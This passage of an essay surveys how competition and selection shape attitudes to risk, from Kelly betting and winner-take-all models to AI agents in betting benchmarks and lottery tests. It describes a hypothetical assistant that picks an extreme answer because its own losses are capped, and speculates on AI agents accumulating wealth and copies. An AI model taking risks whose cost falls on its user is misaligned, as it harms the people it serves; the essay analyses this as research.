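In 2024, Oprea and Robalino ran an experiment to test whether people are more averse to shared risks than to independent ones. Participants stacked up to 50 boxes before a laser fired at a random height. They earned money for each box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. A risk-neutral player would stack 25 boxes, but participants playing alone stacked 19.5 on average. They took slightly less risk when their choice also applied to 30 other people facing the same laser.

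Robson and Robalino report that the difference was statistically significant but only about 0.01 in relative risk aversion. Reluctance to gamble with other people's money could explain it, but the results were in the same direction when participants chose only for themselves and shared the laser with the others. The experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect but is weak evidence for its evolutionary origin, because 30 strangers in a laboratory are a poor substitute for a whole population and people may have learned to dislike shared losses for other reasons.

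## When competition rewards more or less risk than the Kelly rule

In most of the population models above, individuals leave offspring in proportion to what they earn. In many contests, rewards depend on rank instead, such as when one firm wins a patent or investors move their money to last year's best fund. In other contests, players who run out of money are eliminated, or can start again with somebody else's money. These rules can make the winning stake much larger or smaller than the Kelly stake.

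### When only the richest player wins

Suppose 500 all-in bettors and 500 Kelly bettors start with one unit each and play ten rounds, each on their own tosses of the 60% coin. Someone then copies only the richest player. An all-in bettor who wins every toss finishes far ahead of any Kelly bettor. Ten wins in a row are unlikely for any one bettor, but the chance that at least one of the 500 gets them is

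1 − (1 − 0.6^10)^500 ≈ 95%.

If everyone bets on the same tosses, the all-in bettors come out on top only 0.6% of the time.

The result also depends on how many of the richest players are copied. With separate tosses, about three all-in bettors win all ten rounds and the other 497 or so go broke. If someone copied the richest 500 players instead of the richest one, about 497 of them would be Kelly bettors.

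In a longer contest, the winning stake is smaller but can still be far above the Kelly stake. Over 100 rounds, all 500 all-in bettors would almost certainly go broke. But the luckiest of 1,000 players typically gets about 75 heads, and the best stake for a sequence with 75% heads is half of one's wealth. With those tosses, staking half turns one unit into about 480,000, while the Kelly stake turns it into about 3,300. If 500 players who stake half compete with 500 Kelly bettors on separate tosses, one of those staking half finishes first more than 99% of the time, although the typical player staking half loses 97% of their money. If everyone bets on the same tosses, the players who stake half finish ahead only if at least 68 tosses land heads, which has a probability of 6%.

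*On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) examines the common belief that winner-take-all contests breed risk-takers. In its model, a very large population splits at random into groups of m players in each generation. Each player independently draws a result from an inherited lottery. The player with the highest result in each group has m offspring, and the rest have none.

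Small groups can favour caution. Suppose one type always gets 1, while another gets 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, so both average 1. In pairs, the safe type wins two-thirds of its matches against the risky type and takes over the population. In larger groups, the risky players have more chances to get 2.5. If four of them face one safe player, there is an 80.2% chance that at least one gets it, slightly more than their four-fifths share of the group. The risky type takes over in groups of five or more.

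In large enough groups, selection favours the type with the better chance of very high results, almost regardless of average results. Dekel and Scotchmer call this advantage tail dominance. By their criterion, in groups of 1,000, a type with a 1% chance of getting 1.1 and a 99% chance of getting nothing would drive out a type that always gets 1.

This result depends on having many separate groups. Suppose instead that the whole population plays a single contest, in which one type gets 1 or 2 with equal probability and another gets 0 or 2. Someone almost always draws a 2, so a random tie-break decides the winner. With rare mutations, the population switches between the two types and spends about half its time as each, although the first type's lottery is plainly better. A type does prevail in a large population if it can reach higher results than the other ever can, as the all-in bettors can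 in ten rounds. Dekel and Scotchmer suggest that contests for mates could have made men bolder than women, but they call the evidence indirect at best.

Fund managers are in a similar contest when their pay depends on rank. Rtischev lists them among people who take risks for strategic reasons, and describes how, in sailing, a boat that is behind may leave the leader's course even for one it expects to be slower. In the coin example, a manager with 1 unit cannot catch a leader with 1.2 units by copying the leader's 20% stake on the last toss. Staking 45% puts the manager ahead if the coin lands heads. The leader can prevent this by also staking 45%, but then both are betting more than twice the Kelly amount.

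### When the prize is a share of the wealth

A player who wants a large share of the combined wealth has less reason to gamble than one who must finish first. Bell and Cover showed that a Kelly bettor who starts with the same wealth as a rival can expect at least half of the combined wealth. In *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018) ask what an investor should do when the rival's stake is known and the two may start with different amounts. The table applies their one-round condition to the 60% coin.

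| Investor's initial share of combined wealth | Best stake if the rival stakes nothing | Best stake if the rival stakes 20% | Best stake if the rival stakes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% on heads | 20% on heads | 57% on tails |
| 50% | 20% on heads | 20% on heads | 21% on heads |
| 90% | 11% on heads | 20% on heads | 29% on heads |

The bet on tails loses money on average, but each unit of money is a larger share of combined wealth when the rival is poor. If a much richer rival stakes 40% of its wealth on heads, combined wealth is roughly 1.4 times its starting level after heads and 0.6 times after tails. A unit held after tails is therefore more than twice as large a share as a unit held after heads, which outweighs the lower probability of tails. A rich investor already owns most of the wealth, so it has less to gain from the rival's losses and does better to move some way towards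 the rival's stake.

If the rival follows the Kelly rule, the best reply is to follow it too, whatever share of the total wealth each investor starts with. Two Kelly investors are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, since neither has a reason to change their stake. Lo and colleagues also prove that when the rival departs from the Kelly stake, an investor should never depart further in the same direction. If the rival departs only slightly, an investor poorer than the rival should depart in the opposite direction, and a richer one in the same direction.

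These results also hold over many rounds if both investors keep their stakes fixed. A longer contest does not necessarily bring the best stake closer to the Kelly stake, and it did not in a numerical example with up to 101 rounds. An investor whose wealth grows faster than the rival's eventually holds nearly all the wealth, so many stakes work almost equally well against a rival who has chosen a poor one. The Kelly rule is the safe choice for an investor who doesn't know what the rival will do.

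Someone who competes for a share can also gain by making others poorer. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can outlast profit-maximizing firms by giving up some of its own profit, if doing so reduces their profits by more. Friedman's argument that competition selects for profit maximizers therefore fails in such markets, even when outcomes are certain.

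Competition can also preserve several attitudes to risk at once. *Risk and Evolution* (To, 1995) models a population in which each person either produces one unit of a safe good or tries to produce one unit of a risky good, and types spread in proportion to their average earnings. If half the risky ventures succeed and the risky good sells for more than twice the price of the safe one, risk-takers earn more and multiply. Their extra output lowers the risky good's price until both activities pay the same on average. The population settles into a mix in which only risk-loving people take the risk and risk-averse people produce the safe good. Risk-neutral people have no advantage over either group.

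### Firms that pay their owners

The Kelly bettor reinvests all winnings, but a firm's owners usually want to take money out. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) study a firm whose earnings fluctuate at random and which fails when its capital reaches zero. They define profit as the expected value of all payments to the owners, discounted at the market interest rate.

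A firm that maximizes profit in this sense pays out nothing while its capital is below a certain level, and pays out everything above that level. Extra capital protects the firm against a run of losses, but this protection becomes less valuable as capital grows, because failure is already unlikely. Above that level, another unit of capital is worth more to the owners as a payout. Because the firm's capital never rises above this level, each run of losses has some chance of ruining it, and the firm eventually fails with probability one.

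Suppose a firm gains or loses one unit a round on the 60% coin and cannot make larger bets as it grows. If its owners value a payment 1% less for each round they wait, it should keep at most nine units. Starting from nine, it lasts 517 rounds on average, and its expected payments are worth 19.5 units today.

A firm that pays out less than it earns can last forever. If average earnings are m a round with variance s, and the firm starts with capital y and pays out a steady w, its chance of never failing is

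1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s),

as long as m is larger than w. With the same coin and nine units of capital, a firm that pays out 0.1 a round, half of its average earnings, has about an 85% chance of never failing. Its owners pay heavily for this safety, because these payments are worth at most 9.9 units today.

If a profit-maximizing firm can choose between projects, its attitude to risk depends on how much capital it has. When its capital is close to zero, it picks the project with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, as a firm that cared only about survival would. At the payout level, it picks the project with the highest average earnings, whatever the variance.

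Investors prefer to fund profit maximizers, but they may also fund other firms. A firm with unusually good projects can pay the market return and still keep a larger reserve than investors would choose. Dutta and Radner find that if new firms of both kinds keep arriving, the number of firms that will never fail grows steadily, while the number of profit maximizers in business at any time does not. After a long time, almost none of the surviving firms maximize profits. This would not happen if others could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only profit maximizers.

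The result concerns the number of firms, not the wealth of their owners. A profit-maximizing firm that fails has already paid its owners, who can use the money to start another firm with the same policy. A rule can therefore persist among investors even if every firm that follows it eventually fails.

In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) gave people a similar choice in a laboratory. Each participant controlled an account whose balance moved up or down at random five times a second, with a slight upward trend. Participants chose the most cash the account could hold, and the computer paid them anything above that amount. An account that reached zero stayed there for the rest of the period. The period could end at any moment, and any cash still in the account was then lost.

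When the most profitable limit also gave the account a good chance of survival, participants moved towards it. When profit and survival conflicted, they kept too much cash in the account, and they kept doing so under different feedback, odds and framing. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain this. Oprea's supplement shows that participants could have earned more, with less variation, by keeping less cash in the account, because only money outside it was safe. An extremely risk-averse person would have emptied the account at once and gone bankrupt. Oprea concludes that people have a bias towards survival for its own sake, which would help their firms last but leave the owners poorer.

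### Agents that stop when their budget runs out

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses AI agents that maximize their expected total reward over a set number of rounds but must stop if their budget reaches zero. Such an agent cannot lose more than its budget, which encourages it to gamble. But bankruptcy prevents it from earning rewards in later rounds, which encourages caution.

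In one example, an agent has $1 and each round chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The gold coin has an average value of zero, but an agent with $1 can lose only $1. With three rounds to play, starting with the gold coin gives an expected final budget of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with the silver coin. With ten rounds, the silver coin is the better start, because going bankrupt in the first round would forfeit nine rounds of income. An agent with enough money to cover every possible loss picks the option with the highest average value.

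An agent that maximizes expected reward can therefore be reckless, cautious or neutral, depending on its budget and the number of rounds left. This makes it hard to infer an agent's attitude to risk from a few choices. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried the coin game on a few language models available in 2025. Three reasoning models chose gold for the three-round game when the prompt allowed plenty of computation, and silver when they were asked to limit it. All the models chose silver for the ten-round game. This was an informal check with a handful of prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often models behave this way.

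The person who employs the agent may have to pay for losses that the agent ignores. In another example, an AI assistant stops when a user's satisfaction, now at 10 points, falls to zero. It has one answer left to give:

- A moderate answer gains 10 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses 20, for an average gain of 7.
- An extreme answer gains 10 points 95% of the time and otherwise loses 100, for an average gain of 4.5.

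The assistant cannot lose more than its remaining 10 points, so for it the averages are 8 and 9, and it gives the extreme answer. Raising the penalty for the worst result from 100 to 1,000 would not change this, because the assistant would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the employer has to reward outcomes that only safer actions produce, which is impossible if every action can lead to the outcome the employer wants to avoid. Planning over more rounds can also help, because it gives the agent more to lose.

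### When backers replace the losses

In these models, ruin is permanent. Outside money can reverse the result by letting risk-takers return. Suppose all the members of a type stake everything on one shared toss of the 60% coin each round, which would normally ruin the type at the first tails. After each tails, however, backers provide new capital equal to a fraction c of what the type had before the toss. Its growth rate is then

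0.6 × ln 2 + 0.4 × ln c.

The all-in type grows faster than the Kelly type if its backers replace more than 37% of each loss. If they replace half, the all-in type typically grows by 15% a round, while the Kelly type grows by 2%. The bet is no better than before, so all the extra growth comes from the backers.

The new money has to keep pace with the losses. If the backers provide only one unit after each tails, the all-in type never disappears, but it has eight units or more only when the last three tosses were heads, which is 21.6% of the time. The Kelly type's wealth grows without limit and becomes far larger than the all-in type's. Someone who counted agents instead of money could miss this, because the number of all-in agents would not fall.

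Dutta and Radner consider a related case in which a failing firm can raise new capital at a cost. A profit-maximizing firm survives by refinancing repeatedly if the cost is low enough, but if the cost rises with each rescue, its owners eventually prefer to close it.

The table shows which attitude to risk each condition favours.

| Condition | What competition favours |
|---|---|
| Only the best result wins, in large groups with independent luck | The best chance of an extreme result, often with stakes far above Kelly |
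| Only the best result wins, in pairs or very small groups | The option that wins most matches, which may be the safer one |
| Only the richest wins, after many rounds of shared luck | The Kelly rule |
| The prize is a share of wealth and the rival follows the Kelly rule | The Kelly rule |
| The prize is a share of wealth and a richer rival bets slightly too much or too little | A departure from the Kelly stake in the opposite direction |
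| The reward for a risky activity falls as more people take it up | A mix of risk-loving and risk-averse types |
| Firms fail at zero capital and cannot reinvest without limit | Paying owners less than the profit-maximizing amount |
| Losses are capped, the budget is small and few rounds remain | Risk-seeking |
| The budget is small and many rounds remain | Caution until the budget grows |
| Backers replace a large enough part of every loss | Stakes above Kelly, up to staking everything |

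## How current AI agents handle a bankroll

Most of the results so far concern agents that follow a fixed betting rule. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have no such rule, so researchers have begun to give them simulated money and watch how they bet. The most thorough test, *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), had five AI models bet through the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, English football's top division.

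### A season of football bets

Each agent began with £220 and went through the season's 120 matchdays one at a time. It received real odds from shortly before kick-off, match results going back to 1993, detailed player statistics and a computer on which to build prediction models. It could bet on either team to win, on a draw, or on whether the match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. Its reward after each matchday was the change in the logarithm of its bankroll. An agent that knew the true probabilities would therefore do best on average by following the Kelly rule.

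The models might have remembered some results, because their training data ran past the end of the season. Grady and colleagues blocked internet access and told the agents to bet only by explicit rules. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City but had to rely on its prediction model. Remembering results would have raised returns, so it cannot explain why the agents lost money.

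The bookmaker's margin made it harder to profit. The probabilities implied by the odds added up to about 105.3%, so a bettor who picked at random would lose about 5% of each stake on average. With that margin, an outcome the bookmaker rates at 50% returns about £1.90 per pound staked instead of £2. A bettor who correctly puts the chance at 55% should stake about 5% of the bankroll, half as much as at fair odds.

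The agents also had to bet at least once every matchday, but a penny was enough. An agent that bet only a penny each matchday would have lost at most £1.20, or 0.5% of its bankroll, and would have beaten the average return of every model in the test.

| Model (scores from April 2026) | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin | Excess log loss per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
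| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. An update in June 2026 put a later model, GLM 5.2, at about −30%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the two best models in the table, so the April scores may be a poor guide to how their newest models would perform.

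The mean return is an odd summary for a test that rewards log wealth, because a few good runs can offset ruined ones. Taken literally, the benchmark's own reward gives a model an average of minus infinity after a single ruined run, which only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 avoid.

### Bad forecasts and bad stakes

The last column of the table helps separate how well the models predicted from how well they sized their bets. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. At fair odds, if a full-Kelly bettor's log loss is higher than the market's, the bettor's log wealth falls on average by the difference. All five models had a higher log loss than the market on the bets they chose to make, so the right Kelly stake was zero.

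Claude Opus 4.6 placed about 202 bets per run. If it had staked the full Kelly amount for its own probability estimates, one bet at a time, an excess log loss of 0.016 per bet would have reduced its bankroll by about 96%. It mostly staked 15% to 25% of the Kelly amount, or a minimum of a few pounds, and lost 11% of its bankroll.

In one run, the agent's first bets lost money despite a sensible staking rule. Its program gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds implied 12.5%. With those numbers, the full Kelly stake is about 32% of the bankroll. The program used a quarter of that and staked £17, plus £11 on two other bets on the same match, and lost all £28. The agent then rebuilt its model to mix its own estimates with the bookmaker's odds, much as Bill Benter had done in Hong Kong. The agent's bankroll fell to £135 but recovered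 to £219. In 22 of the 25 runs, agents had no general way to handle promoted teams, for which they had little recent data.

Other agents also sized their bets badly. Nearly all discussed the Kelly rule, but in nine runs they used no principled method to size their bets, and in seven they wrote Kelly code but didn't run it when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes, then had trouble formatting its commands, and one garbled command put 98% of its bankroll on Burnley against Luton. In another run it overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked everything on its last bet. In one run, Gemini kept staking a flat £10 until its money ran out.

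GPT-5.4 also discussed Kelly at length, but usually staked a flat share of its bankroll, between 4% and 8%. In its best run it staked 8%, and its bankroll had shrunk to about £108 when it won a bet on an outsider at decimal odds of 10.0 in Arsenal's match against Aston Villa. The Kelly rule would justify an 8% stake at those odds only if the chance of winning were at least 17%, and the odds implied 10%. In a different run GPT-5.4 concluded that it could not beat the market and bet a penny on most matchdays, which was closer to what the Kelly rule prescribes.

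Better staking could therefore have prevented most of the ruin, but a profit required better forecasts. Grady and colleagues asked two people to build betting models in a week. One, with two years' experience of football models, made 5.1%, and the other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. The person who made a profit placed only 39 bets and, by their own probabilities, had a 38% chance of losing money, so one profitable season is weak evidence that anyone could beat these odds. A statistical method from 1997 lost 15.4% but did better than three of the five AI models.

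Some evidence suggests that the agents could have done better with the same data. Experts from betting funds wrote a 52-point checklist of good practice. The experienced human scored 73% on it, and the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 26.5%. When Grady and colleagues showed Opus the checklist, its score rose to 55% and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. Agents lost 11% on average in runs where they kept updating their models and 70% in runs where they never did, but the stronger agents were also more likely to update.

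### Other tests of forecasts and stakes

The Premier League agents bet on a season that had already finished. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four models about each of the tournament's 104 matches a day before kick-off, in June and July 2026, so the models could not have remembered the results. The models could search the web. For each match, they gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and chose a virtual stake of up to $100.

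| Agent (June–July 2026) | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | $650 | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $1,471 | $118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | $322 | +3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| $100 on the favourite every time | 104 | $10,400 | $1,041 | +10.0% |

All four agents picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none forecast better than the betting market by the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. Their returns differ because they chose different bets and stakes. Claude bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time and Grok only 5% of the time, in a tournament where favourites won more often than their odds implied. Luck also matters with so few bets, and the standard error of each return is roughly 8 to 14 percentage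 points, judging by the agents' hit rates and typical odds.

Ding and colleagues call Grok's staking "Kelly-like" because its stakes rose with its confidence (correlation 0.85). But a Kelly stake depends on the edge, and the correlation between Grok's stakes and its stated edge was only 0.13. The agents also had a new $100 limit for every match, like Kelly's gambler who can bet a dollar a week but can't reinvest his winnings. Gemini's average stake of $84 was therefore not reckless in itself, and the test could not show how any of the agents would manage a bankroll that carries over.

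A larger test covers prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) gave seven models news and prices from Polymarket, one such market, recorded between 6 and 12 February 2026, and simulated their trades. Only two models made money. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash returned 17.6% and Gemini-3-Flash returned 6.2%, while the other five lost between 9% and 25%. Each model's average stated confidence was between 81% and 87%, but the models were right on only 43% to 75% of their trades.

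The benchmark set the models' stakes in this test by multiplying each stated confidence by $10, so a model that was 85% confident staked $8.50 whatever the contract cost. If that confidence is a probability, the Kelly stake is 25% of the bankroll at a price of 80 cents, 6% at 84 cents and nothing at 90 cents. Still, all seven models did better with the confidence-based stakes than with equal ones, by 1 to 6.5 percentage points, so their confidence carried some information.

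MiMo's profit could be due to chance. Its average return per trade was only 0.02 standard deviations above zero, which is less than two standard errors over about 5,100 trades at most. A few long shots that paid more than ten times the stake lifted its total. Three of the losing models, Grok-4.1-Fast, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5, lost far too steadily for bad luck to explain. Cheng and colleagues also found that the two winners' returns shrank sharply as the base stake rose towards $1,000, because larger orders used up the cheapest offers.

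*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) let models size their own bets in a play currency. Nine runs began with a million coins each and averaged 6.7 million after four rounds. Predictions with stakes of 10,000 to 40,000 coins were right about 89% of the time, compared with 74% for stakes of 1,000 or less, so stake size was evidently some indication of accuracy. But every run made money in every round, so the experiment hardly tested whether the models would protect a bankroll when their estimates were bad.

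In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a live trading contest, 21 models divide a whole portfolio among stocks or Polymarket contracts. The goal in the Polymarket prompt is to maximize portfolio return, and a public leaderboard ranks the models by profit. Neither makes steady growth a goal. With 21 entrants, ranking by profit can reward lucky risk-taking, as in other winner-take-all contests.

### Which gambles language models say they prefer

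Betting results depend on both an agent's forecasts and its willingness to take risks. Some experiments isolate willingness to take risks by stating the odds and asking models to choose between gambles. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (November 2026) report the newest of these in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. In their basic task, a model chooses between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times to find the guaranteed amount at which the model switches. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5 on their scale, because the amounts are whole numbers.

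Scores for OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the lottery's average payoff, compare it with the guaranteed amount and pick the larger. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they were prompted to reason first or shown all the guaranteed amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. A neutral score may therefore reflect how a model answers lottery questions more than a stable attitude to risk.

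Wording had little effect on the choices of three of the four leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. The researchers rephrased the question in 37 ways and added 31 sentences that should not matter, such as a remark that a financial adviser would review the answer. Claude Opus 5's switching point shifted by about 0.9 tokens across these versions, even with the most extreme fifth left out, and by 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the guaranteed amounts together or separately. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable model, but its figures measure variation and show the opposite.

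The size of the gamble mattered more. In another task, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times an average amount, with equal probability, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows each model's approximate discount, which is how far below the average it valued the gamble. The last column converts the discount at $10 million into relative risk aversion, assuming the agent has no other wealth.

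| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million | Implied relative risk aversion at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 1.9 |

At the highest stakes, Gemini and Opus 5 come close to logarithmic utility, which implies a discount of 13%. But the question omits how much money the agent already has. A Kelly bettor with $100,000 would be practically risk-neutral about a $10 gamble and would discount the $10 million one by about 13%. GPT-5.6 Sol's neutrality at $10 is therefore consistent with both expected-value maximization and Kelly betting with an ordinary bankroll. A discount of 5% or 10% on a $10 gamble is too cautious for either.

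The models may also be copying human caution about large sums. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) notes that people become more risk-averse when experimenters raise real payoffs, but not when they raise hypothetical ones. The models became more risk-averse as payoffs rose, even though their payoffs were hypothetical.

Context changed some models' answers too. Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.8 when choosing for a person, while Opus 5 switched at 9.1 and 8.0. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 in both cases. In a scenario about a teachers' pension fund, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 6% a year for ten years over an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. It calculated that the gamble had the higher geometric mean, the measure a Kelly investor would use, but refused it because the fund had pensions to pay. On the final sums alone, that choice implies a relative risk aversion of at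 least 1.8.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse. The models chose between portfolios described by an average return and a standard deviation, and had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), which left no room to calculate. That may be why none was risk-neutral. The models ranked portfolios consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed when the researchers moved an option to a different place in the list or added a plainly worse third option. Buchanan and Foster could also set one model's risk aversion to a chosen level with further training.

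Earlier studies also found caution that depends on the set-up. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini were generally more risk-averse than human respondents in four sets of lottery choices. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), prompts designed to change risk attitudes did so in every model tested. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports that GPT-4o chose the gamble with the highest expected utility less often as the randomness of its output increased.

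None of these choices had consequences for the models, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. GPT-5.4's behaviour gives some support to this warning, because it explained the Kelly rule but then used a different rule to size its bets. Giving the same model both kinds of test would check this directly, but so far the lottery results are for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, while the Premier League results are for their predecessors.

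### Why a league table is not selection

These tests involve no market selection, because nothing carried over between runs. Grady and colleagues started each run with £220 and did not give winners more money or make more copies of them. The agents also did not bet against one another, so none gained from another's mistakes.

The agents' results from a single Premier League season would have been a poor guide for an investor deciding which of them to fund. The best runs of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each returned about 34%, but Gemini's other four runs lost 91% on average. When Grady and colleagues resampled the daily results of Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate new seasons, about a third of the simulated seasons ended in profit. A backer who kept every agent that made money would therefore keep Opus 4.6 about a third of the time, although it loses money on average.

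Adding more agents would not necessarily make such a test more reliable. The World Cup models came from four companies, yet they picked the same favourites, and in eight matches all four were wrong. If agents' results are that closely correlated, adding more of them reveals little about which staking rule would last, and only testing over more seasons would help.

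## Would competition among AI agents select for growth maximizers?

Unlike the agents in these betting tests, AI agents that trade, invest and bid for work in a real economy might keep their winnings and gain copies by doing well. The argument that growth maximizers would then take over has four premises:

1. Agents keep their gains and stake them again, so wealth compounds.
2. Copies of an agent have the same attitude to risk as the original.
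3. The contest lasts long enough for growth rates to outweigh luck.
4. Agents of one type share their risks, so they win or lose together.

If all four premises hold and every type faces the same odds, each type behaves like a single bettor. Breiman's theorem then implies that the type that stakes the Kelly share ends up with almost all the wealth. AI agents only partly meet these premises.

### Who keeps the profits and what copies inherit

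AI agents rarely own what they earn. When a trading program makes a profit, the money belongs to the firm that runs it, and the firm decides how much the program may stake next. If the firm withdraws the profits each week and gives the program the same budget again, the program is like Kelly's gambler with a dollar a week, and the firm earns most from a program that maximizes average gains. If the firm leaves the profits in the account, they compound, but the growing fund still belongs to the firm, which can hand it to a different model at any time.

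The second premise looks stronger, because copying a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) reproduces them exactly. But a model's attitude to risk also depends on its instructions. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious when choosing for a person than for itself. New versions can also differ. OpenAI's full-size models moved from mild caution to near risk neutrality between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 because of new training, not because cautious copies lost money.

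Copies may also inherit luck, because a firm that copies a profitable agent may give the copy the same customers, data and market. Selection could then favour agents that take long shots, as in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*. Suppose one type's agents all enter a market where they grow by 10% a round. Another type's agents each try a separate new market, where one in ten finds growth of 30% a round and the rest find none. The second type grows by only 3% in the first round, but it is ahead by round 12 because the lucky tenth pass their markets on to their copies.

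### How long the contest lasts

On the 60% coin, a Kelly bettor needs about 1,050 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10% of their wealth each round. A trading agent that makes one independent bet an hour makes that many bets in about six weeks. An agent that makes one large investment a quarter would need more than 260 years, but developers replace their leading models within months.

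Agents who overbet heavily fall behind much sooner. Against someone who stakes half their wealth, the Kelly bettor reaches the same 95% certainty after about 107 rounds. A contest of a few hundred rounds would therefore eliminate the most reckless agents but leave a wide range of cautious ones.

### Whether copies fail together

Copies of one model that face the same question are likely to make the same mistake. Even the World Cup agents, which came from different companies, mostly picked the same favourites. But copies often work on different tasks. If a thousand coding agents serve a thousand customers, most of their failures are separate, while a security flaw in the model could affect all of them on the same day.

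*Evolved Preferences* (Hanson, 1997) asks whether evolutionary pressure would change what our descendants value. In a follow-up message, Hanson cited Robson's work on shared and independent risks and suggested that the difference between them might explain why people worry less about car accidents than about war or plague.

The same distinction would apply to AI agents. Suppose the copies of one type of agent take many separate gambles, which together increase their number by 20% a round, but in one round out of 20 a shared flaw also removes 99% of them. The average number of copies would still rise by 14% a round, but the typical number would fall by almost 5%. Selection would favour a type that took the separate gambles freely but gave up some growth to avoid the shared flaw. The type as a whole would maximize growth, although each member would look risk-neutral in everyday work.

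### Selection by wealth, customers and developers

Selection works directly through wealth when agents trade with capital that stays in their accounts. If they save at equal rates, it favours the agents whose bets are closest to the Kelly bets. An AI agent's saving rate usually depends on how much its owner leaves in the account, so an agent whose owner withdraws little can accumulate wealth faster than one that bets better.

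Customers and investors select agents by their past results, and the risk attitude they favour depends on how they use those results. If they move their money to the top-ranked agent, they favour stakes far above Kelly, as other rank contests do. If they divide work in proportion to average results on many separate tasks, they favour risk neutrality. Clients who leave after losing half their money favour stakes below Kelly, which make such a loss much less likely.

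Developers select through the reward they use in training. Standard reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise its average reward over many episodes. A model that goes broke in one episode starts afresh in the next. The attitude to risk that the model learns depends on how the developer converts money into reward. The table gives the best stake for a model that starts with $1,000 and bets once on the 60% coin.

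| What the developer rewards | Best stake |
|---|---|
| Final wealth | $1,000 |
| The logarithm of final wealth | $200 |
| 1 − e^(−0.01 × final wealth) | about $20 |
| Average wealth in the worst tenth of episodes | nothing |

Training on expected total reward therefore favours risk neutrality about money only if the reward is money. In the Premier League test, the reward was the change in log wealth, so training on it would favour the Kelly rule.

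Two practical problems blur this contrast. A reward based on log wealth is minus infinity after ruin, so a developer has to substitute a finite penalty. If ruin counts as no worse than losing 60% of the bankroll, staking everything on a single toss scores better than staking 20%. Training on final wealth, in contrast, would push the model towards smaller stakes when episodes are long. Over 100 rounds, the all-in policy wins less than once in 10^22 episodes, so no training run would include a win, and the policy with the highest true average would score zero.

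*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that trained language models to improve their worst results instead of their average. It presents a method that lets a user choose the degree of risk aversion each time the model runs. Operators could then choose how cautious a model is, so the copies that spread might not keep the original's caution.

### Would reckless AIs gamble themselves out of power?

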